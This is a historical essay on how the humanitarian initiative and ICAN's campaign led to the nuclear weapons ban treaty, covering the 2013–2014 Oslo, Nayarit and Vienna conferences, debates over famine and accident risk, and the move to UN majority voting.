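ICAN at first campaigned for a different goal, a nuclear weapons convention like the 1997 draft by IPPNW and its partners, under which inspectors would check that nuclear-armed states dismantled their arsenals. Costa Rica submitted a model text to the NPT's members in May 2007, and Malaysia submitted one to the UN General Assembly in a document dated January 2008. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, backed the idea in October 2008. In their study of the treaty's origins, Borrie, Spies and Wan cite an ICAN strategy from August 2010 that still aimed at negotiations on a convention.

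A ban is simpler than a convention because any government can adopt it for itself, by agreeing not to possess nuclear weapons, use them or help anyone else do so. Nuclear-armed states can't stop such a treaty by refusing to take part.

The idea of a ban took shape at small meetings. Norway and Switzerland paid for a workshop in the Swiss village of Glion in June 2011, and a Norwegian think-tank, the International Law and Policy Institute, gathered experts in the English village of Amersham that September. Several people at Amersham later helped start the intergovernmental conferences of 2013 and 2014. Borrie attended several of these events, so he knows the history first-hand but was also part of it. On 4 May 2012, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, veterans of the cluster munition campaign who now worked for the British group Article 36, publicly argued for a ban without the nuclear-armed states.

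Beatrice Fihn, who later became ICAN's director, set out the reasoning in *The Logic of Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Fihn begins with the effects of a nuclear explosion over a populated area, which would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people at once and leave more injured than any state or agency could cope with. Possessors reply that they keep the weapons to prevent war, but she answers that this can be true only until deterrence fails, "which, one day, it will". She argues that weapons that do unacceptable harm to civilians cannot remain legal, so governments should begin by clearly rejecting them. In *Support a Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Fihn accepts that banning the weapons is different from eliminating them, but hopes that a ban will be a "catalyst".

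Her prediction is the weakest step. A risk that never shrinks makes failure certain in the long run, but governments might reduce the risk or find a substitute for deterrence before then. A ban does not lower the risk by itself if the states with nuclear weapons ignore it.

Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat, gives a more tactical reason for the humanitarian argument in his book *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*. Williams quotes him as saying that a discussion of facts would be "more difficult to criticize" and might isolate the nuclear-weapon states. Ray Acheson, who directed Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, had called for a change of frame in an October 2009 article, *Time to Reframe the Debate*. Acheson's book *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* (2021) makes the case in feminist terms. It argues that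 governments with nuclear weapons had presented themselves as the realists and dismissed everyone else as naive, and that the others stopped waiting for their permission and wrote a treaty without them.

According to Williams, the Norwegian government was also ICAN's main funder from 2010 to 2015, with Austria and Switzerland giving smaller sums. Norwegian money helped ICAN open offices in Oslo in 2010 and Geneva in 2011. The central government's funding ended after a right-wing coalition won the autumn 2013 election. Williams, citing Kmentt, links this money to ICAN's switch from a convention to what she calls a "more ambitious" ban, though she qualifies this with "allegedly". A ban is more ambitious only in defying the nuclear-armed states, since it demands far less than a convention of the states that negotiate it.

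The dates suggest that Norway, a NATO member, was ahead of the campaigners. Støre spoke of outlawing nuclear weapons without consensus six months before ICAN adopted a strategy that still sought a convention. Egeland (2019), in *Oslo's "New Track"*, draws on interviews and internal papers from the Norwegian foreign ministry. He concludes that a new treaty outlawing the weapons was a key aim of the centre-left government from 2010 onwards, and rejects the theory that radicals later hijacked a neutral discussion of facts. ICAN's page now describes Norway's aim in almost the same words, so it adds little independent support. Williams considers civil society the main force behind the later conferences. That may be right for 2014, but in 2010 Norway's government was already considering the option that the campaigners later adopted.

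### How ICAN worked

ICAN is a coalition with a small staff. Existing organisations, such as doctors' associations, peace groups and churches, join as partners and lobby their own governments. By November 2022 it had 652 partners in 107 countries. Partners also spoke for themselves. When governments negotiated the treaty in 2017, ICAN submitted two working papers, while its members and partners submitted about eighteen, by Borrie and colleagues' count.

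Fihn, Matthew Bolton and Elizabeth Minor explain the campaign's method in *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons*, published in Just Security in 2017, shortly after ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. They call it "primarily a discursive one", meaning that it aimed to change how people talked about nuclear weapons. The campaigners wanted people to see the weapons as outdated machines with repulsive effects instead of symbols of status. ICAN therefore pressed governments to give the floor to survivors, people from test sites, doctors, faith leaders and relief workers, and complained when organisers left women or speakers from poorer countries off a panel. These speakers knew things that strategists did not, and diplomats could hardly dismiss a survivor such as Setsuko Thurlow for lacking expertise.

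The campaigners were equally careful about vocabulary. They avoided the language of deterrence, which they considered abstract, and when officials called for realism, they asked what was realistic about trusting deterrence to work forever. Fihn, Bolton and Minor use "nuclear-armed states" instead of the NPT's "nuclear-weapon states", a term that gives five countries a recognised status. The campaigners also distanced themselves from arms control, with its inspections and penalties, and wanted a treaty that would make outcasts of governments that kept the weapons.

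Some of their allies used ridicule. Wildfire, a satirical website founded by Richard Lennane, mocked governments that praised disarmament while relying on American nuclear weapons as "weasel states". Kmentt credits Wildfire and ICAN with helping to convince governments that the existing approach to disarmament would not work. Williams sees the mockery as contempt for the security worries of American allies. Ridicule may well have encouraged states that were already sympathetic, but it gave an American ally with a dangerous neighbour little reason to change its mind.

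Much of the work was routine lobbying. Campaigners cold-called politicians and held breakfasts for friendly officials. At the UN, they checked which countries were due to speak next and took talking points to those delegations. They also relied on friendships with diplomats from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. This helps explain how ideas from a few small meetings could soon appear in government statements.

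### Kellenberger's speech and a phrase in the NPT

The most influential early advocate of the humanitarian argument was Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president. On 20 April 2010, two weeks before the NPT review conference, he addressed the diplomats accredited in Geneva. In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, Kellenberger (2010) said that governments must not conduct the debate "only on the basis of military doctrines and power politics" and that it "must ultimately be about human beings".

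He based the ICRC's right to speak on its experience in Hiroshima and on its recent study of whether it and other agencies could help victims of nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. He said that some countries had a limited ability to respond, but that there was very little international capacity and "no realistic, coordinated plan". The destructive power of nuclear weapons had grown by a factor of many thousands during the Cold War, but the ability to help victims had not grown to match.

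Kellenberger went slightly further on the law than the International Court of Justice had in 1996. The court had left open whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Kellenberger found it "difficult to envisage" how any use could comply with the laws of war, though he stopped just short of calling every use illegal. He appealed to all states never to use the weapons again, whatever their view of the law, and to fulfil their existing duty to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate them. He did not propose a ban without the nuclear-armed states.

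Two of his medical claims were weaker. He said that survivors risked passing genetic damage to future generations, but decades of research on survivors' children have found no such effect. He also said that deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki doubled or tripled over the following five years. That is plausible only if he counted from the first day, since nearly all the deaths came within a few months. His main argument, about the lack of help, did not depend on either claim.

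The review conference ended on 28 May 2010 with a final document that all parties accepted, including the five nuclear-weapon states. In it they said they were deeply concerned about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". They also repeated that all states must always comply with applicable international law, including the laws of war. Williams traces much of this language to Kellenberger's speech and to lobbying by the Swiss delegation and the ICRC. France and other nuclear-weapon states objected before giving way. An American official told Williams that the wording caused "consternation" in Washington until government lawyers "fine-tuned it in subtle ways".

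The wording suited both its backers and the nuclear-weapon states. Governments had invoked the horror of nuclear war many times before, including in the UN General Assembly's first resolution in 1946 and the NPT's opening words. But Ritchie (2014), in *The Story So Far*, notes that they had never used this phrase in an NPT final document. He says that its backers wanted to move the debate away from deterrence and strategic stability. The words "any use" helped them because they covered even a small weapon fired at warships on the open sea, the example Britain had described to the judges in 1995. The nuclear-weapon states could reply that expressing concern about nuclear weapons did not make their use illegal, and that "applicable" law left room to argue about which rules apply. The phrase also stood outside the document's 64 numbered actions, so it obliged nobody to do anything. Caughley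 (2013), in *Tracing Notions about Catastrophic Humanitarian Consequences*, nevertheless credits it with giving nuclear disarmament "new impetus".

### The Red Cross resolution and two joint statements

On 26 November 2011 the wider Red Cross movement took up Kellenberger's position. Its Council of Delegates, in which the ICRC sits with the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and their federation, adopted the resolution, although Williams attributes it to the ICRC. The difference mattered politically because the ICRC is a Geneva institution with a professional staff, while the national societies have volunteers in almost every country, including the nuclear-armed ones, and can approach their own governments. The delegates repeated that it was difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could be lawful, and called for negotiations to prohibit their use and eliminate the weapons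 completely.

Governments followed on 2 May 2012, when the Swiss ambassador Benno Laggner read a statement for 16 countries, counting the Holy See, at a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2012 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2012) lists Laggner as the speaker. The countries said that all the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons. Norway and Switzerland also hosted an event on how a regional nuclear war would affect the climate and harvests, where researchers warned that famine could threaten well over a billion people.

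In *Calm Before The Storm*, an account from the month after the meeting, Mukhatzhanova (2012) thought the nuclear-weapon states looked unprepared. They replied with legal arguments: the American delegation said the legality of a nuclear strike depended on its precise circumstances, Britain recalled that the World Court had not found every use unlawful, and France said its deterrence policy was consistent with international law. None of them addressed whether anyone could help the injured. The chairman's summary gave three paragraphs to the humanitarian and legal questions and mentioned the lack of means to respond.

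Mukhatzhanova also reports that Norway announced its Oslo conference during this meeting, which ran from 30 April to 11 May. Williams writes that Espen Barth Eide announced it as foreign minister two months before the 2 May statement, but Støre held that post until Eide replaced him in September 2012. Mukhatzhanova's account is safer to rely on because she wrote it within weeks of the event.

The second statement, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the humanitarian dimension of nuclear disarmament* (2012), came on 22 October 2012 at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. All the signatories from May signed again, and the total rose to 34 UN members plus the Holy See. The new signatories included Algeria, Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands, where other countries had tested nuclear weapons. Three NATO members, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, also signed.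 The signatories dismissed the phrase "limited nuclear exchange" as "a contradiction in terms", so diplomats were now rejecting the strategists' vocabulary much as ICAN did.

They also asked all states to step up their efforts to "outlaw" nuclear weapons. Based on that word, Moyes and Nash's group, Article 36, published the news under the headline *35 countries call for ban on nuclear weapons at United Nations*. The headline overstates the request, because the paragraph containing "outlaw" also gives verifiable elimination as the only guarantee against use and mentions the NPT's Article VI as a way to achieve it. NATO governments could sign this wording without accepting a separate ban, and its vagueness probably helped attract more signatories.

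### Did critics give the 2010 plan a chance?

The 2010 plan had 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The American officials whom Williams interviewed complain that other governments gave up on the plan almost at once. Susan Burk, who led the US delegation in 2010, thought that some states wanted to "reinvent the wheel" and never gave it a chance. The Obama administration had just agreed cuts with Russia in the New START treaty, and its officials felt that whatever they did, someone would say the next day that it was not enough. Kmentt's account supports them on the timing. He dates the start of the humanitarian initiative to 2011, when the plan was barely a year old and he saw no tangible progress on it. The plan did not ask the nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress until 2014. The Norwegian government's *Review of the consequences for Norway of ratifying the Treaty* later called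 the plan ambitious and described those years as a time of strong political will to reduce the nuclear threat.

In May 2012 the campaign group Reaching Critical Will judged that states had carried out only five of the 22 disarmament actions. The count proves little, because the group wanted a new approach and was writing only two years into a five-year cycle. Governments could have made their own assessment at the Vienna meeting, but according to the group's *May 2012 E-News* they did not review the plan thoroughly.

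The critics had better reasons for impatience in the years before 2010. The duty to negotiate was forty years old. In 2000 the parties had agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but some governments then went back on them. Mukhatzhanova adds that many non-nuclear states had accepted a weaker disarmament plan in 2010 in exchange for a 2012 conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place.

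Supporters also denied that they had abandoned the plan. In a working paper that the United Nations (2015) published for the next review conference, they presented their humanitarian work as a way of carrying out Action 1, the general commitment to policies compatible with a world without nuclear weapons. That was a fair description of speeches and research, but it is less convincing for Norway, whose foreign minister was thinking about outlawing the weapons before the plan existed. Fihn is more candid. She agrees that frustration helped the ban's cause but denies that it was the reason for the ban. She bases the case for a ban on the harm the weapons do, so on her argument it would have been right even if the plan had gone well.

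Laura Kennedy, the American ambassador in Geneva, told Williams that critics who wanted faster progress should have helped her push Pakistan, which was blocking talks on ending the production of bomb material. She had a point, since the five nuclear-weapon states were not to blame for every failure. But Pakistan could block the talks only because they were held in a forum that works by consensus, and Støre had wanted to get away from such forums since February 2010.

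## 2013 and 2014: the conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on what nuclear weapons do to people. Delegates heard from experts and survivors and gave their governments' views, but they did not negotiate. At the end of each conference, the host published non-binding conclusions in its own name, which no delegation could veto.

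| Conference | States | NPT nuclear-weapon states present | What the host did at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 4–5 March 2013 | 127 | None | Published three findings |
| Nayarit, 13–14 February 2014 | 146 | None | Called for a legally binding instrument |
| Vienna, 8–9 December 2014 | 158 | United States, United Kingdom | Published a summary, then made a national pledge |

### Oslo

Espen Barth Eide, Norway's foreign minister, opened the Oslo conference by assuring delegates that it was not a substitute for existing forums. He said it would centre on "the humanitarian consequences of actual use", as Ritchie quotes him in a volume Borrie co-edited. Peter Maurer, Kellenberger's successor at the ICRC, told a Norwegian news agency that the humanitarian perspective had "never been at the top of the discussion", according to News in English's *Nuclear weapons conference attracts global crowd*.

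The official programme, *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), lists mostly technical speakers. Patricia Lewis, research director at the London institute Chatham House, explained how the weapons work. Andy Haines, a professor of public health, covered deaths and medical needs. A scientist from Norway's military research institute presented an explosion scenario. Masao Tomonaga had been a small child in Nagasaki in 1945, but he was on the programme as a doctor. He directed the city's Red Cross hospital for survivors and described the medical effects.

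In the afternoon Kanat Saudabayev, a politician who chaired a presidential commission on non-proliferation, spoke about the Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. The organisers placed him in a session on long-term damage, between a UN development official who dealt with restoring people's livelihoods and an emergency adviser from the World Food Programme. Delegates heard about test victims as part of the evidence on long-term damage, rather than in a separate ceremony. According to Williams, Saudabayev said that 70 per cent of the victims of testing were children or grandchildren of the people first exposed. That is hard to reconcile with the research on survivors' children in Japan, which has found no inherited harm, unless he was also counting people who grew up on contaminated land.

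Eide's conclusions, in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), came to three findings:

- It is unlikely that any state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion, and it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so.
- The use and testing of nuclear weapons have demonstrated their devastating immediate and long-term effects.
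- The effects of an explosion, whatever its cause, will cross national borders.

Few people disputed that the effects of nuclear weapons were already known. Elaine Bunn, then a Pentagon official, told Williams that colleagues who opposed attending had argued, "There's nothing new here". But a government could know what a bomb does to a city without ever having asked its health ministry what would happen next, or considered how a nuclear war between two distant countries would affect its food supply.

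### Who would help the injured

In the last session in Oslo, speakers from organizations that would have to respond to a nuclear detonation took up that question. They came from the Norwegian and Romanian radiation authorities, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, and the ICRC unit for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical emergencies. Kmentt, who would run the Vienna conference 21 months later, co-chaired the session.

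A nuclear explosion over a city destroys most of the hospitals that would treat the injured, as happened in Hiroshima. Burn patients need intensive care for weeks, and even a rich country has few specialised beds. Help must then come from outside, through blocked streets and perhaps through fallout. To protect their staff, relief agencies cannot send them in until someone has measured the radiation. They might also have to consider the risk of a second explosion.

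At the end of the session, Akira Kawasaki of ICAN told delegates it was clear that nobody could "coordinate and deliver any meaningful humanitarian response", according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Nuclear preparedness?* (2013). The hosts' language hardened over the following year. Eide had written that an adequate response was "unlikely", but eleven months later the Mexican chair wrote that "it is a fact" that no state or organisation had the capacity to provide one, and that nobody could create it. Austria agreed that no such capacity existed, but called future capacity "unlikely ever to exist". It also conceded that coordinated preparation might help, for example after terrorists exploded an improvised device.

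Austria's concession was right, because the strength of the finding depends on the number and size of the bombs. It is very strong for a war and weaker for a single small explosion. By a standard rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so the level at seven hours is a tenth of the level at one hour, and at two days about a hundredth. People downwind who stay in a cellar or a large building for the first day can avoid most of the dose, if they are told to do so. But shelter does not help people who have been burned by the flash or are trapped under a collapsed house, and after an attack on many cities no intact region would be left to send help.

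Campaigners argued that prevention was necessary because there was no cure, and Austria called prevention "the only guarantee". Governments that rely on deterrence can agree, since they regard deterrence as prevention. On 5 March, while the Oslo conference was still in session, the American ambassador Laura Kennedy said in Geneva that her government knew the humanitarian consequences and would avoid them through nuclear security and steady reductions (Acheson and Dalbert, *The CD addresses Oslo*, 2013). The lack of a cure makes a failure of prevention more serious, but it doesn't settle which kind of prevention works.

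### Famine in countries that were not at war

A nuclear explosion can harm other countries through fallout, refugees and disrupted trade, but the most far-reaching claim was about food. Ira Helfand, an American physician who spoke for ICAN in Oslo on long-term effects, had published *Nuclear Famine: A Billion People at Risk* the year before.

The argument is that burning cities produce black smoke, and sunlight warms the soot so that it rises further, into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so it stays for years, spreads round the world and blocks part of the sunlight. The surface becomes colder and drier, growing seasons shorten and harvests fall. Food prices rise, exporting countries keep their grain at home, and people who already spend most of their income on food go hungry.

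Researchers usually start from a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities, a tiny fraction of the explosive power in the world's nuclear arsenals. In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that such a war would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and calculated an average global cooling of about 1.25°C lasting several years. Crop models based on such results gave losses of roughly 10 per cent in American maize over a decade. Helfand reasoned that more than 900 million people were already malnourished and could not survive a cut that large in their diet, and that several hundred million others depended on imported food. In late 2013, after new work on Chinese wheat and rice, he doubled his estimate of the number at risk to two billion. The figures in both editions are for people at risk, not predicted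 deaths, although campaigners sometimes conflated the two.

In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people each country could feed after a nuclear war once trade had stopped. They estimated that the 100-bomb war would kill 27 million people in the explosions and fires and leave another 255 million without food by the end of the second year. A larger war between the same two countries, producing 47 million tonnes of soot, would leave about 2.5 billion without food, and a war between the United States and Russia, producing 150 million tonnes, would leave more than five billion without food. Most of these people would live in countries that had not been bombed.

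The estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming an amount of smoke. In their model, far less soot reached the stratosphere and the climate changed only slightly. Robock's group objected that Reisner's had modelled a thinly built suburb, with too little fuel for the fires. In 2020 researchers at the Livermore laboratory found that both groups could be right, because smoke from lightly built areas washed out quickly, while densely built areas could send up enough to cool the climate for some years.

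In 2025, at the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. It reviewed the whole chain from the choice of targets to the response of farmers and markets, and found large uncertainties at each stage, including the amount of combustible material and the height of the smoke. The committee did not settle on a death toll, and recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare their results. The UN General Assembly began setting up its own panel of scientists in late 2024, and that panel is due to report in 2027.

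Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, writes that the findings on consequences and risks rest on "empirically demonstrable facts". That is true of burns and radiation sickness, but nobody has observed a nuclear famine, and the models used to estimate one disagree. His argument about who bears the harm holds despite this uncertainty. A government that relies on deterrence accepts some chance of hunger in countries that have no part in its disputes or decisions. Kmentt complains that the nuclear-weapon states have never gone beyond acknowledging that the consequences exist, and he suspects that a detailed discussion would force them to admit that they accept harm to bystanders as necessary. Even a modest probability of large crop failures gives a country like Mexico grounds to ask them about that harm.

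### Nayarit

The Mexican organisers gave survivors more prominence than the Norwegians had. *Statements and presentations to the second conference on the humanitarian impact* (2014) places the testimony of the hibakusha before the working sessions on the economy, public health and the risk of an explosion. Toshiki Fujimori, an official of Nihon Hidankyo who had lost a sister in Hiroshima, passed on his father's description of the city on the day after the bombing. His father had seen a water basin full of corpses and the bodies of schoolgirls along the river, where they had apparently jumped to escape the fire. Hearing this first made it harder for delegates to treat the later presentations on trade, infrastructure and hospitals as abstractions, and those technical papers countered the complaint that campaigners had only emotion to offer.

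In *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the chair, Mexican deputy foreign minister Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, concluded that rebuilding would take decades and that the poor would suffer most. He also listed "future hereditary pathologies" among the effects of radiation, a claim that goes beyond the evidence from Japan.

Then he went much further than Eide had, saying that the discussions should lead states to new standards "through a legally binding instrument" and that it was time to start a diplomatic process with a fixed timetable and a suitable forum. He proposed the 70th anniversary of the bombings, in August 2015, as the milestone, and ended by saying, "Nayarit is a point of no return." Williams writes that this surprised even Kmentt, whose government had just offered to host the next conference.

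Gómez Robledo gave a historical reason: "in the past, weapons have been eliminated after they have been outlawed." That has been true in some cases, but in others a change of policy came first. Most declared stocks of chemical weapons were destroyed after the 1993 convention, but the United States and Russia, which owned nearly all of them, had joined it. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, three years before states signed a treaty against them, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs around 1990 without any ban.

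Allied states objected before the chair had spoken. Germany's delegation said that nuclear weapons had "greatly contributed" to preventing war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and that the comparison with landmines failed because landmines had never had a central role in the international system. It expected governments to negotiate a nuclear weapons convention one day, "on the way down to Zero", but said that going ahead without the nuclear-weapon states might "antagonize important players" and damage the NPT. The Dutch delegation argued that a ban could not guarantee elimination without those states, and that the debate had to recognise security as well as humanitarian concerns.

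Germany therefore accepted the goal but disagreed about the order of the steps toward it. Its case depended on the belief that patient talks with the nuclear-armed states would produce results, and its delegation said that current conditions allowed further progress. Ukraine's delegation, also in Nayarit, described its country's disarmament, in which 170 launchers were destroyed and 1,300 warheads were sent to Russia. Within two weeks Russian troops had begun to seize Crimea. Hope for another round of Russian and American cuts faded that spring, which weakened the German argument for waiting. The invasion also made allied governments in Europe less willing to give up American protection, as a ban would require.

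### The risk of an accident

Mexico devoted a session of the Nayarit conference to the risk of accidental nuclear detonations. Deterrence theory deals with governments' decisions about whether to attack, so it has little to offer on accidents caused by a faulty sensor or an exhausted officer. Gómez Robledo named human error, cyber-attacks on command networks, terrorism and the spread of weapons to more countries as sources of danger.

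Some false alarms were already well known. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. In April 2014 Chatham House published *Too Close for Comfort*, which described 13 incidents since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. Patricia Lewis was its lead author. Heather Williams, one of her co-authors, did not support a ban but shared the concern about accidents.

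Accidents add to the cumulative risk that comes with keeping nuclear weapons. Let p be the probability of a nuclear explosion, by accident or by decision, in any one year. The probability of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the probability of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one explosion is whatever remains:

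P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly probability p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one explosion in 50 years is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 per cent. Both values of p are illustrations, and nobody knows the real one. The record since 1945 is little help in estimating it. The chance of reaching the 2014 Vienna conference without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident would have been about 50 per cent if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent if it had been 0.1 per cent. Sixty-nine years without such an explosion are thus less than twice as likely under the lower figure, which is too small a difference to establish with confidence which figure is closer to the truth. Near misses are ambiguous too, because each one shows both that something went wrong and that a safeguard or a person stopped it.

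Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) argued that even if the probability of a nuclear explosion is low, the consequences make the risk unacceptable, and that the risks "increase over time". This could mean that the cumulative chance of an explosion rises with every year that passes, which follows from arithmetic alone, or that the yearly chance is rising, which needs evidence. In 2014 the evidence was mixed. Relations with Russia were getting worse and networks were becoming more exposed to hackers, but the total number of warheads was still falling.

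If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and governments cut it by a tenth every year, the total chance of an explosion never reaches 10 per cent, however long one waits. Taking missiles off high alert, which Austria also recommended, would help reduce the yearly risk, and a government can do it while keeping its weapons. Austria concluded that only total elimination gives assurance against an explosion. Elimination would remove the danger of a launch by mistake, but a state in a crisis might rebuild the bomb in secret, and the conferences did not estimate that risk.

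### Vienna and the Austrian pledge

*Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015) reports that the Vienna conference was the largest of the three. For the first time, two of the five nuclear-weapon states sent delegations. Pope Francis and the UN secretary-general sent messages, and the Holy See also issued a paper in which it argued that reliance on deterrence had made the world less secure. Earlier popes had tolerated deterrence on conditions, such as progress towards disarmament, so this was a real change for an institution with followers in most NATO countries.

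People from test sites spoke alongside the hibakusha. Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal woman from South Australia, told delegates that the black mist of 1953 had killed, blinded and sickened people. In a technical paper, Arjun Makhijani of the American Institute for Energy and Environmental Research said that cancer rates were higher near the Nevada test site, especially among women. Her account and his paper complemented each other, because she could describe what had happened to her community but could not prove the cause, while disease rates can reveal a pattern without identifying any one victim.

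The Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna* records that Adam Scheinman then delivered the American statement. He spoke directly after the test victims' testimony, although the organisers had set aside time for governments' statements later, and many people in the hall thought this tone-deaf. He later explained that there had been a miscommunication over the timing, which is plausible. But the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, so it looked especially bad for its representative to seem impatient to move on. In Washington, officials who had opposed attending took the reaction as proof that the organisers had been against them from the start.

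According to Austria's summary, a majority of delegations wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons within "an agreed legal framework", which could include a convention. "Many" supported a new instrument to prohibit the weapons, and "a number" preferred the step-by-step approach. Article 36's *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014) reported that 44 states, or 28 per cent of those present, called for a prohibition. Williams is therefore right that a ban did not have overwhelming support at the conferences, and she found no nuclear-armed or allied state that had spoken in favour of one. The summary also went well beyond a discussion of facts by comparing nuclear weapons with torture, which the world had come to reject on moral as well as legal grounds.

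After reading out the summary, the hosts read a second text in which Austria (2014), acting "solely in her national capacity", promised to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties banned biological and chemical weapons for all states, but no treaty banned nuclear weapons for all of them. Austria did not mention a ban treaty, and governments could in principle fill the gap with a full convention or some other measure, so states that had not been among the 44 could also support the text. They could sign up one at a time, without needing a conference to agree. As they did so, the text became known in May 2015 as the Humanitarian Pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*. Williams counts 114 signatories.

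Baum (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few weeks after the conference, called the pledge "smart and timely", though not perfect, and urged all nations to support it. The discussion had officially had no goal, but the pledge produced a list of governments that had committed themselves to one. The treaty talks of 2017 drew on that list.

### Did the nuclear-weapon states boycott the conferences?

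Kmentt writes that the nuclear-weapon states "boycotted the humanitarian conferences". Williams calls this a myth. In 2024 she interviewed American officials who had worked on the subject, and they rejected the word "boycott" because "nobody cared enough" and because the five states had not coordinated.

The evidence on Oslo favours Kmentt. The five issued a joint statement that the conference would "divert discussion away from practical steps". In Geneva, the British, American and Russian ambassadors all called it a distraction on the same day. Emails released by the British government under a freedom of information request suggested that London had planned to attend but stayed away for the sake of unity among the five. Williams herself cites these emails, though they are no longer online and she knows them from documents of the time. The five coordinated when they agreed on a joint explanation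 for their absence, even if few senior people in Washington gave it much thought. India and Pakistan did attend.

American officials also remember being confused. Kennedy recalled that when she first discussed the meeting with her Norwegian counterpart, "the format and goals were unclear". They had some reason to be wary, since Egeland's research shows that Norway's government had been aiming at a new treaty since 2010, even though Eide publicly emphasized facts.

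Nayarit is harder to judge. State Department officials offered to send an expert to speak about responding to a nuclear incident. Susan Burk and her successor, Scheinman, both told Williams that Mexico published the agenda before the United States had agreed to it, and the offer went unanswered. This is the best evidence that the organisers kept a nuclear power out. The expert's absence also affected the substance, because the chair later stated as fact that nobody could provide adequate help, and an American specialist might have told the delegates what preparation can do. But Williams has only American recollections from ten years later, and none from Mexico. A host does not normally need one guest's approval for its programme, and the United States could have attended anyway and spoken from the floor. Officials also told her that other members of the five, Russia above all, were "outraged"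 at the idea that Washington might break with them by attending, though they denied that this decided the matter. Mexico's chair closed the conference by repeating the invitation to the nuclear-weapon states.

Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, only France and Russia stayed away from Vienna altogether. The United States and Britain attended, and China sent a non-governmental representative. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under-secretary for arms control, had said beforehand that some organisers described the conferences as education and others as a path to a ban, and that with the second goal "we cannot agree". American and British officials came after Austria assured them that the initiative was in line with the NPT and that the summary would reflect all views. The summary did so, but Austria then read out the pledge, and American officials felt misled. Keeping the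 two texts separate was formally honest, but Austrian diplomats must have known how it would look to guests they had told that the conference was not heading for a ban treaty.

Williams regards the conferences as a lost chance for a "big tent", in which nuclear-armed states and everyone else could have kept educating the public about the consequences of nuclear war without tying that work to a political result. She may be right that more governments would have stayed, but Oslo had already been a meeting of that kind, and none of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states attended. In the months after Vienna, a senior American official tried to find out what more the United States could do on disarmament. He told Williams that a leader of the ban movement answered, "I'm not interested in the U.S. doing more."

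## 2015 to 2017: negotiating the treaty, and what its text says

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2015 to review the treaty, but failed to agree on a final document. The states that wanted a ban then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide and no state has a veto. A UN conference adopted the TPNW on 7 July 2017.

### The move to majority voting

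By Williams's count, 159 states backed a joint statement on humanitarian consequences at the review conference, up from 16 in 2012. But the nuclear-weapon states, led by the United States, denied that there was a legal gap to fill and opposed deadlines for disarmament. Kmentt, speaking for 49 countries, complained of "a reality gap, a credibility gap, a confidence gap, and a moral gap".

The conference broke down over the Middle East instead. The draft final document called for a UN conference by 1 March 2016 on ridding the region of weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the deadline as arbitrary, and Canada insisted that any talks include Israel. Adam Scheinman, the American diplomat who had spoken in Vienna, told Williams that other states might otherwise have blocked the document because its disarmament section was too weak. Campaigners had already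 complained that the draft "sells out nuclear disarmament".

One idea that survived from the draft was a working group, open to all UN members, on measures to carry out Article VI of the NPT. Scheinman had worked hard for this passage, which Russia disliked and Austria found too timid, and he wanted the group to operate by consensus. After the draft failed, supporters of a ban wrote their own version of the proposal. The General Assembly set up the group on 7 December 2015, according to UNIDIR's *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016). The resolution encouraged general agreement but kept the Assembly's ordinary rules, so a majority could decide.

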